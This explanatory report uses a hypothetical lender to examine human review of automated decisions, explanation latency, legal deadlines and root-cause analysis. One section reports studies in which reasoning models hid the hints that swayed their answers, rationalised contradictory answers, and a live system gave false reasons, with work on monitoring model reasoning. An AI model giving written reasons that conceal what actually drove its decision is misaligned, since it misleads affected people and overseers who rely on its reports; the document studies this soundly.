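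Independent information may matter more than either. The successful programmers generally got new evidence by running a test that the agent had not run, but the bankers and recruiters in the European experiment had no way to get any. A loan officer who can open the original payslip, phone the employer or ask the applicant about a gap in income may discover something the system got wrong. An officer who sees only a score and the five figures behind it can only weigh the same figures differently, and the system may well be better at weighing them.

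Some experimental evidence supports recording a reviewer's judgement before the output appears. Dissanayake and colleagues point to research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing software to make people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that this could reduce overreliance on AI. That helps when people accept too many wrong answers, but it would have done little for the bankers and recruiters, most of whom lost money by accepting too few correct ones. The lender would need to know which of these problems its reviewers have before it redesigned their screens.

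Another approach narrows the answers a person chooses from. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that has a known probability of containing the right one. If the set has a single answer, the system acts alone. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose from all the answers. The method would suit sorting insurance claims into 20 categories better than loan decisions, where a set containing both "yes" and "no" rules nothing out. With only those two answers available, the method works much like an ordinary confidence threshold.

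### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it is especially well documented in visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in at most 10% of the images. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists.

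Professional training does not remove the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports on clinicians who read the same breast X-rays in two settings. In one, half the cases contained a cancer. In the other, the researchers' cases appeared among what seemed to be ordinary patients, and 1% contained a cancer. The clinicians missed cancers in the second setting that they found in the first. The settings differed in other ways too, but the paper notes that the clinicians should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, which would have led them to miss fewer cancers in the second setting.

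*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. They report fewer of the real ones, raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that nothing is there. This reluctance can be reasonable, since a faint suspicion is more likely to be mistaken when almost every case is fine. But people also look at fewer objects in each image, so they miss some targets because they never look at them.

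Signal detection theory shows how much the first mechanism can do alone. Suppose the lender's reviewers correct 70% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct decisions while the system's error rate is 3%. Now the lender improves the system. The reviewers remain equally able to tell wrong decisions from right ones, and still consider a missed error about 4.5 times as bad as a false override. They adjust only how much evidence they demand before changing a decision, so as to minimise the total harm. The detection rate then falls as follows:

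| System's error rate | Detection rate | Errors among 6,000 reviewed | Errors missed | False overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70% | 180 | 54 | 116 | 170 |
| 1% | 54% | 60 | 28 | 38 | 66 |
| 0.3% | 35% | 18 | 12 | 9 | 21 |

Applicants are much better off in the last row than in the first, even though reviewers catch half as large a share of the errors. A board that saw only the detection rate might conclude that its reviewers had become careless. The rate would fall further if reviewers also began to skim the files, as the eye-movement research suggests they might. At error rates of 1% and 0.3%, review slightly increases the number of wrong decisions but still reduces total harm, assuming a missed error is much worse than a false override.

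Reviewers may also check less because checking no longer seems worth the effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs drafted by another AI. The instructions said to count each lookup of a line in a company's accounts as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 ÷ 600 minutes) contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. When allowed only one lookup, it caught about a third of the planted errors, about twice as many as it would have caught by choosing a line at random.

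The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but the lender can do the same calculation. If a review takes 12 minutes, always catches an error when there is one, and saves 10 hours of work per error caught, reviewing saves time overall when more than 2% of decisions are wrong. At a detection rate of 60%, the threshold rises to 3.3%, above the system's error rate of 3%. A reviewer who senses that reviewing no longer saves time may start to skim, even though no one has decided that skimming is acceptable. The calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants whom the system wrongly refuses.

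*Individual differences* describes seven attempts to improve people's search for rare targets, only one of which worked. Making people respond more slowly and having two people search together both failed. The successful attempt inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. Requiring the lender's reviewers to keep each file open for 12 minutes might therefore achieve little unless they used the time differently.

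Adding independent reviewers helps only under some conditions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced both misses and false alarms, but in one experiment it did not reduce misses when targets made up 10% of cases, because individuals were missing more than half of them. Majority voting likewise reduces misses only when reviewers each miss fewer than half of the errors. With three independent reviewers, the majority misses 35% of errors if each reviewer misses 40%, but 65% if each misses 60%. The lender could instead act whenever any one of the three objected, which would cut misses to 22% in the second case but cause many more false overrides.

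Most of this research concerns images, and reading a loan file is a different task. A loan reviewer has time and documents to compare, while a tumour may appear on a scan only as a faint shadow. It would still be unwise to assume that loan officers are immune to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* summarises research that found it in drivers, radiologists and airport security staff.

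### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Organisations rarely publish how often their reviewers catch errors, so evidence from outside the laboratory consists mostly of review times and appeals. The best-known review time comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described software that compared the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

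On paper, doctors reviewed 100% of these refusals, but they spent little time on each. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 claims took 100 hours. Even if the doctors had spent all of those hours on the most doubtful cases, they could have given two minutes each to only 3,000, or 1%. The average does not show how many of the refusals were wrong, and a simple list of covered diagnoses might be right nearly every time. Cigna argued that the software sped up payment of routine claims and that nobody was denied care because the review happened after treatment.

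Patients in California sued in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed, including arguments based on insurance plan wording that assigned medical necessity decisions to a medical director. At that stage a court asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a valid claim, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked. But it suggests that promising human review can have legal consequences when the review takes only a second.

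### Decisions reversed on appeal

Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the US government's own health insurance for older people, often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, found that the insurers running these plans refused 3.2 million requests for approval in full or in part in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. These figures include all refusals, whether or not software influenced them.

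People who appeal are not a random sample, so their results do not show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. They are more likely to have a strong case, a persistent doctor or a document that was missing the first time. Multiplying the appeal rate by the reversal rate shows that insurers reversed about 10% of all refusals. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld refusal was right, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the unappealed refusals were wrong, to 98%, if all of them were.

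A random sample narrows this range considerably. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 requests for approval that 15 of the largest insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. Expert reviewers estimated that 13% had met Medicare's rules. The year, the insurers and the standard all differ from KFF's, so the two figures do not contradict each other, but they show how far a reversal rate on appeal can be from an error rate. Neither figure measures how many wrong refusals a human reviewer had already prevented.

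The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish some of the same information about content moderation. Their transparency reports must describe how they use automated moderation, give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, and state how many decisions they reversed after complaints. The largest platforms must report twice a year. Platforms also cannot settle complaints by automated means alone, so qualified staff should supervise the handling of complaints about automated removals.

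Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts, users complain about 40,000 of the removals, and staff restore 12,000 posts. The platform could report a reversal rate of 30% of complaints or 1.2% of removals. Treating the second figure as the software's error rate assumes that users complained about every wrongful removal. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the software left up, since their authors have no reason to complain. To estimate the error rate, the platform would have to recheck random samples of both removed and remaining posts, preferably without telling the checkers what the software had decided.

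### What the lender can infer from its coverage

Coverage alone gives only an upper limit on how many errors reviewers could have corrected. If the lender's 240 errors are spread evenly across its decisions, reviewers who cover 75% of those decisions can correct at most 180 errors, and they may have corrected none. The limit is still useful when coverage is very low, because review cannot have corrected errors in a class of decisions that nobody reviews.

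Review times can lower that limit. If 1,200 of the 6,000 reviews were too short for anyone to have opened the file, only 4,800 remain, and the most errors that reviewers could have caught falls to 144. Long reviews don't raise the minimum above zero, because a reviewer may have spent 12 minutes on the equivalent of rerunning the supplied example. The lender should look at the distribution of times as well as the average, because a mean of 12 minutes could come from 6,000 careful reviews, or from 3,000 reviews of 24 minutes and 3,000 in which the reviewer just clicked through.

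With a measured detection rate, the lender can estimate how many errors its reviewers correct. Its test with 100 seeded errors gave a rate of 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 70%. If the seeded errors were as hard to spot as real ones, reviewers would correct between 90 and 126 of the 180 errors that reach them, and between 114 and 150 errors would escape in total. The lender also needs the false override rate. If reviewers wrongly changed 2% of the correct decisions they saw, they would introduce 116 new errors while correcting about 108.

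## Does a faster explanation mean a better one?

When a reviewer misses an error, the applicant may be the only person left who could spot it, and they need an explanation to do so. The hypothetical lender reports a median of six days for its 400 explanation requests, a figure that depends first on when the lender starts and stops counting.

### When the clock starts and stops

The lender should measure explanation time from when any member of staff receives the request. If an applicant phones on Monday and the call centre logs the request on Thursday, the applicant has already waited three days. Where the law requires notice without a request, the time runs from the decision.

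The time limit in US credit law starts even earlier. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, explains in its interpretation of Regulation B that an application is complete once the creditor has all the information it normally considers, and that the creditor then has 30 days to notify the applicant. A lender that takes 25 days to decide has five left to send the notice. If an applicant misses the creditor's deadline for providing further information, the creditor may require a new application, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The creditor's records then count the applicant's one long wait as two short ones.

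The clock stops only when the applicant receives an adequate explanation. An acknowledgement doesn't stop it, and neither does a letter citing "internal policy", which is expressly an insufficient reason under Regulation B. If the lender sends such a letter on day 2 and proper reasons on day 20, after a complaint, the latency is 20 days. Many case-management systems would record this as two requests, one closed in two days and the other in perhaps a week, so the lender needs to link repeat requests about the same decision.

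### Where six days go

Producing an explanation involves five stages. For one typical request, the lender's six days might divide like this:

| Stage | What staff do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the record | Match the applicant to a decision and its file | half a day |
| Reconstruct the decision | Recover the model version, cut-off and inputs in use that day | 3 days |
| Generate the explanation | Run the explanation method | under a minute |
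| Check it | Compare the reasons with the file and the recorded outcome | 1½ days |
| Put it in usable terms | Write it for the person who asked | 1 day |

Much of this time is spent in a queue. Reconstructing a decision is also slow because the lender's systems have changed since it was made. If the lender refused an applicant on Monday and retrained its model on Tuesday, it may now refuse the same person for a different reason, or approve them. The applicant may also have paid off a credit card since, and an explanation based on today's balance would describe a decision the lender never made. If the score came from a credit agency, the lender has to ask the agency about it.

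Agents are even harder because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and its supplier may have withdrawn the version the lender used. A second run may not reproduce the first, so the lender has to rely on what it logged at the time.

A faster explanation tool would save this lender less than a minute. A lender that wants to know how much each stage contributes to the total time should add up the mean times for each stage. The stage medians don't generally sum to the median total, because one request may be slow in reconstruction and another in checking.

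### Who is asking

A person affected by a decision needs to know what counted against them, whether the facts were right and what to do next. The law sets their deadline, and often their own circumstances do too, such as when a landlord will hold a flat only until Friday.

A loan officer reviewing the case needs an explanation before the decision takes effect, during a review that lasts about 12 minutes. An explanation that takes six days is useless to the officer. The officer also needs more detail than the applicant does, including where each input came from.

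Regulators usually want the records behind an explanation, and they set their own deadlines. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, for instance, the Commission's AI Office must set a deadline whenever it requests information about systems it supervises, and it can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer. A board, which may meet only once a quarter, needs to know about patterns, such as whether short credit histories explain most refusals of people who recently moved to the country.

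In a single latency figure, hundreds of instant explanations on reviewers' screens would hide the weeks that some applicants waited. The lender's six-day figure should cover only affected people, with separate figures for anyone else.

### Requests that are still open

Suppose the lender tracks each of 100 requests for 40 days after receiving it. Staff answer 80 within that time, and 20 are still open at the end.

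| Days since the request | Answered so far | Share of the 80 answered | Share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| 9 | 50 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 20 | 72 | 90% | 72% |
| 30 | 76 | 95% | 76% |
| 40 | 80 | 100% | 80% |

Among answered requests, the median wait is six days and the 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten people have a reply, is 20 days. Among all 100 requests, the median is nine days and the 90th percentile is more than 40 days, because only 80 people have had an answer by day 40. The lender should report the 90th percentile for all requests as "over 40 days" until ten more people have their explanations.

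The same mistake distorts comparisons between months. If the lender calculates latency on the requests it closed each month, ignoring the oldest cases in March keeps March's figure low. Clearing them in April raises April's figure, even though April's staff did the better work. Grouping requests by the month they arrived avoids this.

At any month's end, though, some requests are weeks old and others arrived yesterday. Statisticians who study survival times have a standard way to use both, the Kaplan–Meier method. It estimates the share of requests still open after t days as:

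**S(t) = product, over each day up to t on which staff answered a request, of (1 − requests answered that day ÷ requests open and under observation that day)**

Suppose 50 requests arrived 40 days ago and another 50 arrived ten days ago. Staff answered 60 of the 100 within ten days, leaving 40% open. Of those 40, the lender can follow only the 20 older ones past day 10, and staff answered half of these by day 40. If we treat the later answers as one step for simplicity, the estimated share still open at day 40 is 0.40 × (1 − 10/20), or 20%. Dividing the 70 answers by the 100 requests would suggest that 30% are still open at day 40, which is unfair to staff because they have had only ten days to answer half the requests.

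The method assumes that new requests will progress as old ones did, so it makes a lender with a growing backlog look faster than it is. An applicant who withdraws a request after five weeks without a reply hasn't received an explanation, and the lender should publish the number of such withdrawals beside the latency figures. It should also report rejected requests separately, such as those where it couldn't confirm the person's identity.

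### Legal time limits and what they require

| Rule | Time limit | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | One month from the request, with up to two more where necessary | Meaningful information about the logic of the automated decision |
| US credit, Regulation B | 30 days from a complete application; where reasons come only on request, 30 days from the request | Specific principal reasons for the refusal |
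| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None stated | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US prior authorisation, from 2026 | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise seven calendar days | A specific reason for the refusal |

Under Article 12 of the GDPR, an organisation that needs the extra two months to answer a request must tell the person within the first month and give reasons. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in solely automated decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the decision in one person's case.

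On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer's score was good, so the refusal seemed to make no sense. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to show how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it.

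The words "actually applied" matter most for interpreting a latency figure, because a prompt, readable explanation would still fail the Court's test if it described something other than what produced the decision. The Court also ruled that a company that considers some of the information protected as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't automatically exclude such information from disclosure.

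US credit law is older and more specific about form. Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) lists what a notice to a consumer must contain, including the action taken, the creditor's regulator and, at the creditor's choice, either the specific reasons or a statement of the right to ask for them. If the creditor chooses the statement, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the creditor has 30 days from receiving the request to reply (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). An applicant could therefore get a notice on day 30, ask on day 90 and learn the reasons on day 120, with every deadline met. Businesses with revenue above $1 million have less protection, because a creditor only has to notify them within a reasonable time.

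Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some people whom the GDPR leaves out, because it doesn't require a decision to be solely automated. The European Commission's *Article 86*, the text as consolidated in July 2026, gives a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" to anyone subject to a decision that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it. If the invented lender operated in the EU, the GDPR right would most clearly cover the 2,000 decisions that nobody reviewed, and Article 86 could extend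 to the 6,000 in which an officer relied on the system's output.

The Act's general application date is 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but those rules are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions apply from the August date if they were not already in force and the Omnibus did not postpone them. On that reading, Article 86 already applies.

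A lender could dispute this by arguing that no system is high-risk yet, because the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. It could also cite the amended Article 111, which exempts operators of most systems in use before the Chapter III date unless the design later changes significantly. No court has settled the point, but a lender that prepares explanations now loses little if either argument succeeds.

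The shortest deadlines in the table come from American health insurance. They limit how long insurers can take to decide on prior authorisation, which is approval of a treatment before the insurer will pay for it. The limits took effect in January 2026 and cover Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the children's programme CHIP. They apply to medical items and services but not to prescription drugs (National Health Law Program, 2025). Insurers that sell plans on the federal exchange are exempt from the time limits, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Final Rule Impacts Payers’ Approval and Denial Practices*.

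The length of the permitted extension is easy to misread. McDermott Will & Emery describes a standard limit that can be extended to 14 days in total, while Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* (2024) describes an extension of up to 14 days, which would make the total 21 days. An insurer should check the regulation for its type of plan before programming a deadline into its software.

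CMS, the government agency responsible, requires an insurer to approve a request, refuse it with a specific reason or ask for more information, as its *Prior Authorization API* sets out. The agency declined to define "specific reason" in the regulation. Manatt quotes its examples, which include a citation to the coverage criteria and an explanation of why the documents didn't support the treatment. Citing a clause of the plan might satisfy the rule, but a patient would learn far more from being told that the insurer never received the scan.

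### One refusal, explained in two ways

An organisation that meets its deadline still has to choose what kind of explanation to give. Suppose the lender's model scores each applicant and approves those with at least 600 points. Every £1,000 of debt subtracts 10 points, every year of credit history adds 10 and every £1,000 of annual income adds 5. One applicant scores 560, so the lender refuses the loan.

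Feature attribution takes the gap between an applicant's score and a comparison score and divides it among the inputs, so the result depends on who the lender compares the applicant with.

| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Effect on score | Average just above the cut-off | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | £8,000 | £3,000 | −50 | £7,000 | −10 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 6 years | −40 | 6 years | −40 |
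| Income | £32,000 | £30,000 | +10 | £31,000 | +5 |
| Score | 560 | 640 | −80 | 605 | −45 |

The main reason for the refusal is debt when this applicant is compared with all applicants, but the short credit history when the comparison is with people who only just qualified. Both calculations are correct, and under the CFPB's interpretation of Regulation B, lenders may use either comparison to choose the reasons in a notice. Two American lenders with identical models could therefore lawfully give this applicant different main reasons.

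A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have led to approval. Here, reducing the applicant's debts to £4,000 would have added 40 points, which would have been enough. So would an income of £40,000 or four more years of credit history. All three answers are equally valid mathematically, but the applicant can't speed up a credit history the way they can pay off a debt. Applicants can also easily mistake a counterfactual for a promise, when the lender may have raised its cut-off by the time they have repaid £4,000.

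Either kind of explanation reveals a wrong input only if it includes the value the lender used. Someone who owes £4,000 would find "Your debts were too high" plausible, but would see the mistake at once in "We counted debts of £8,000".

Scores from real models are harder to divide among the inputs, because the inputs interact. Suppose a model subtracts 60 points only when an applicant has both high debts and a short history. Removing either one restores the 60 points, so a method that tests one input at a time attributes 60 points to each, a total of 120 for a 60-point penalty. The Shapley method, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, attributes 30 points to each.

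Krishna, Han and colleagues studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They compared six attribution methods on several datasets, including one on German credit applicants. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how to rank them and even whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered this problem at work and had no principled way to resolve it. Better software doesn't remove the disagreement, because its cause is mathematical. A lender can at least choose one method and one comparison group in advance, state them in its letters and avoid picking whichever reason looks best.

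### When the stated reasoning leaves out the cause

Asking a language model why it made a decision is a tempting shortcut that would take seconds. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an organisation could forward a tidied version just as quickly.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such reasoning can be trusted in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned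 it, so readers could not take a detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

Hints planted by researchers are an unusual influence, and results on ordinary questions are milder. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether A is larger than B and then whether B is larger than A. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, is rationalising at least one of its answers. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test catches only contradictions, so a model that consistently marked down applicants from one district and always gave another reason would pass.

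Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer written reasoning generally made it easier for an observer to predict how a model would behave, and that asking the model follow-up questions helped further. Both approaches take time. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, which compares honest and dishonest reasoning under similar conditions rather than measuring how much an observer can learn as a model reasons for longer.

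Companies have since replaced all the models in the hint and contradiction tests, so those percentages don't describe current products. But *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* reports false reasons from a live risk-scoring system, so the problem has not disappeared. Written reasoning is useful for investigating a decision, but a lender needs other evidence before giving that reasoning to an applicant as the cause of the decision.

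Many firms would struggle to provide that evidence. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, run with the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding financial firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The regulators linked the partial understanding to models bought from other companies. FICO, which sells credit scores, reported in *The State of Responsible AI* (2021) that 65% of the 100 executives surveyed said their company couldn't explain how specific AI decisions were made. The FICO survey is old, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject. Both surveys relied on firms' opinions of themselves and didn't test whether they could explain a decision.

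### The case for speed, and for preparing early

Speed still matters, because people often need an explanation before they can act on a decision. An applicant who hears on day 2 that the lender misread a payslip can correct the error while the flat is still available. According to a manual for companies from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), people often need an explanation before they can exercise other rights, such as claiming compensation or going to court. Healthcare Dive reports similar reasoning behind the American prior authorisation rule, since a specific reason should help doctors resubmit a request or appeal. Insurers reverse a large share of the refusals that people appeal, so waiting weeks for a reason can mean going weeks without a treatment the patient was entitled to.

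A faster explanation also helps other customers. The sooner one applicant learns enough to complain about a defect, the sooner the lender can find it and the fewer people it affects.

Reconstruction is a better place to save time than checking or writing, the stages where staff catch false or unintelligible reasons. If the lender saves the inputs, the model version, the cut-off and the attribution when it makes each decision, it largely eliminates the three days of reconstruction, and the typical request then takes about three days in total. The faster explanation is also likely to be more accurate, because it comes from the data and the model that produced the decision. US creditors that send reasons with every refusal, the first of Regulation B's two options, already have to work roughly this way.

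Preparing the raw material for everyone takes little effort, but the lender doesn't have time to check every explanation. If a check takes 20 minutes, 400 requests need about 133 hours a month. Checking the explanations for all 3,000 refusals would take 1,000 hours, and the lender has 800 for all its reviews. It could generate an explanation for every refusal, check a sample before sending them, and examine in full any that an applicant questions.

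A stored explanation can also go out of date before anyone reads it. Suppose the system recommends approving a loan, but a loan officer rejects it because a payslip looks forged. The saved attribution explains the system's recommendation, but the applicant wants to know why the lender rejected the loan. The record has to include the officer's reason, written at the time, or the lender will be explaining a decision it didn't make. Keeping more personal data for longer creates legal and security risks, so the lender needs a date for deleting it.

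### Checks to report beside latency

The lender can test fidelity on a random sample of the explanations it has sent. To test a counterfactual, staff rerun the stored model with debts of £4,000 instead of £8,000 and check whether the score reaches 600. To test an attribution, they change the input named as the main reason to its comparison value. The score should move by about the stated amount, and by more than it does when they change inputs the letter left out. If inputs interact, staff also have to change them in combination.

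Staff can adapt the hint experiment to test an agent built on a language model. They take a test file, add a note that should be irrelevant, such as a colleague's remark that the applicant seems unreliable, and check whether the decision changes. If the decision changes and the explanation doesn't mention the note, the explanation fails. Staff need to run the file several times with and without the note to separate its effect from the model's ordinary variation.

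These tests have limits. Changing one input alone can create an applicant who couldn't exist, with large monthly repayments and no debt, and a model may behave strangely on such a case. A letter can also pass the test for every input it names while leaving out a more important one. Small samples make the pass rate uncertain. If 45 of 50 explanations pass, the rate is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

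Comprehension needs a separate test, because a reader may not understand even a perfectly faithful explanation. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the person must be able to understand the decision and challenge it. To test this, the lender could give anonymised letters to people who resemble its applicants and ask them which facts counted against the person, what change would have altered the result and how to contest the decision. Asking whether the letter was clear is easier but much less useful, because people can think they have understood a reason when they haven't. The lender could also ask real applicants the same questions, although those who reply may be the more confident readers.

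Suppose 30 of 50 test readers answer all three questions correctly. The lender's figures for the 100 requests it followed would then look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median latency, all requests | 9 days |
| 90th percentile, all requests | over 40 days |
| Answered within 30 days | 76% |
| Explanations that pass the fidelity test | 90% |
| Readers who understand the explanation | 60% |

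If the pass rate is the same for quick and slow replies, about 68 of the 100 people received a faithful explanation within 30 days (76 × 0.90). The lender shouldn't multiply again by 60% without checking whether the same letters fail both tests, since the most faithful letters may also be the hardest to read. Testing fidelity and comprehension on the same sample of letters would let the lender measure how many people received true and usable reasons within the time limit.

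## Can AI failures be traced to a clear cause?

An applicant can learn from a good explanation that the lender counted £8,000 of debts when they owed only £4,000. The lender still has to find out how the wrong figure got into the file and how many other files contain wrong figures. Its monthly report gives a root-cause identification rate of 80%, because staff recorded a cause in 16 of 20 failure files. The meaning of that figure depends on what the lender logs as a failure and how much evidence it requires before closing a file.

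### Failures and ordinary errors

Some wrong decisions are not caused by a defect. If a model correctly estimates that each of 100 applicants has a 95% chance of repaying, about five will default anyway, and an investigation would find nothing to repair. Some of the lender's 240 monthly errors are like this. If the lender logs them all as failures, it will add many unsolvable cases to the denominator, but if it logs none, it could miss that a model has started to estimate a 95% chance for people whose real chance is 80%.

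A more useful definition of failure is system behaviour that does not meet the organisation's requirements. Wang and colleagues take their terms from dependability engineering, in which a fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of the specification. At the lender, an outdated debt record could be the fault, the wrong debt total the error, and the refusal of someone who met the lending criteria the failure. The specification also needs statistical limits, such as a maximum default rate among applicants rated at 95%. A model that drifts past such a limit has failed even if no single decision looks wrong.

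The results also depend on whether the lender counts wrong decisions or the faults that caused them. If one outdated data feed causes 50 wrong refusals and staff open a file for each, finding that one fault closes 50 files. Opening one file per fault avoids this, but staff often can't tell that two refusals share a fault until they have investigated both. The lender could log each event as it comes in, merge related files later and publish both counts.

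### Three standards of proof

The least demanding standard is a plausible account, in which someone who knows the system reads the file and records a cause that fits the facts. This is quick and often right, but more than one cause may fit. If wrong refusals rise the day after the lender retrains its model, an investigator may blame the retraining and miss that a credit agency changed its file format on the same day. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) catalogues the mistakes language models make in this kind of diagnosis, including causal claims that the evidence doesn't support and explanations that put the effect before the cause.

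A stronger standard is a reproduced failure. Staff recreate the conditions, make the failure happen again, and check that it disappears when they change the suspected cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a precise version for systems in which several AI agents take turns. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is a "decisive error" if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success:

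**Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with the mistake corrected) = 0**

If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues select the earliest.

Agents can behave differently each time they run, so one successful rerun after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. Suppose the lender reruns a failed application 20 times without changes and gets the right answer six times. With the suspected step corrected, it gets the right answer 18 times out of 20. The correction clearly helps, but one successful rerun would not have shown this, because an unchanged rerun had a 30% chance of succeeding. Rare failures take more reruns to reproduce. If an agent misreads a payslip one time in 20, staff need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

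The third standard is a fix that stops the failure from recurring, which tests the supposed cause in real use. Even if a fix doesn't work, the failure may not recur for a while by chance. Reducing that chance to about 5% takes three months without a failure if it used to occur about once a month, and 18 months if it occurred about every six months. A fix can also stop a failure without showing what caused it, as when restoring last week's software reverses all of this week's changes at once. The lender should therefore record, for each file, whether staff reproduced the failure and how long the fix has held.

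### One refusal, six possible causes

The applicant scored 560 points against a cut-off of 600, and the true debt figure would have added the missing 40. A thorough investigation might find all of the following:

| Where investigators look | What they find | What would have led to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The credit agency was two months late in recording that the applicant had repaid a £4,000 card debt | A prompt update by the agency |
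| Software | The agency corrected its record a week before the application, but the lender imports updates monthly | A daily import |
| Model | It ignores credit history from abroad, where the applicant had four more years | Counting those years, worth 40 points |
| Threshold | The lender raised the cut-off from 550 to 600 in the spring | The old cut-off |
| Reviewer | The officer had a statement showing the repayment but didn't open it | Opening the statement |
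| Policy | Managers let officers skip the documents when a score is well below the cut-off | A rule to check every debt |

Each of these counts as a decisive error because changing it alone would have produced an approval. An investigator who stops at the data will blame the agency and correct one record. One who goes on to the software will change the import schedule, which helps every applicant who has recently repaid a debt. One who goes on to the policy will reach the managers, and could then examine the budget that led them to save reviewers' time. The inquiry has no natural end, so in practice it stops when investigators run out of time, reach something they can fix, or reach a decision they would rather not question.

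The threshold row shows why a counterfactual test isn't enough to identify a fault. With a cut-off of 550, the lender would have approved this applicant, but also others it had good reason to refuse. The cut-off worked as intended, so it was a condition of the refusal but not a fault. The model's treatment of foreign credit history is harder to classify, because the lender may have deliberately excluded that history for lack of reliable data.

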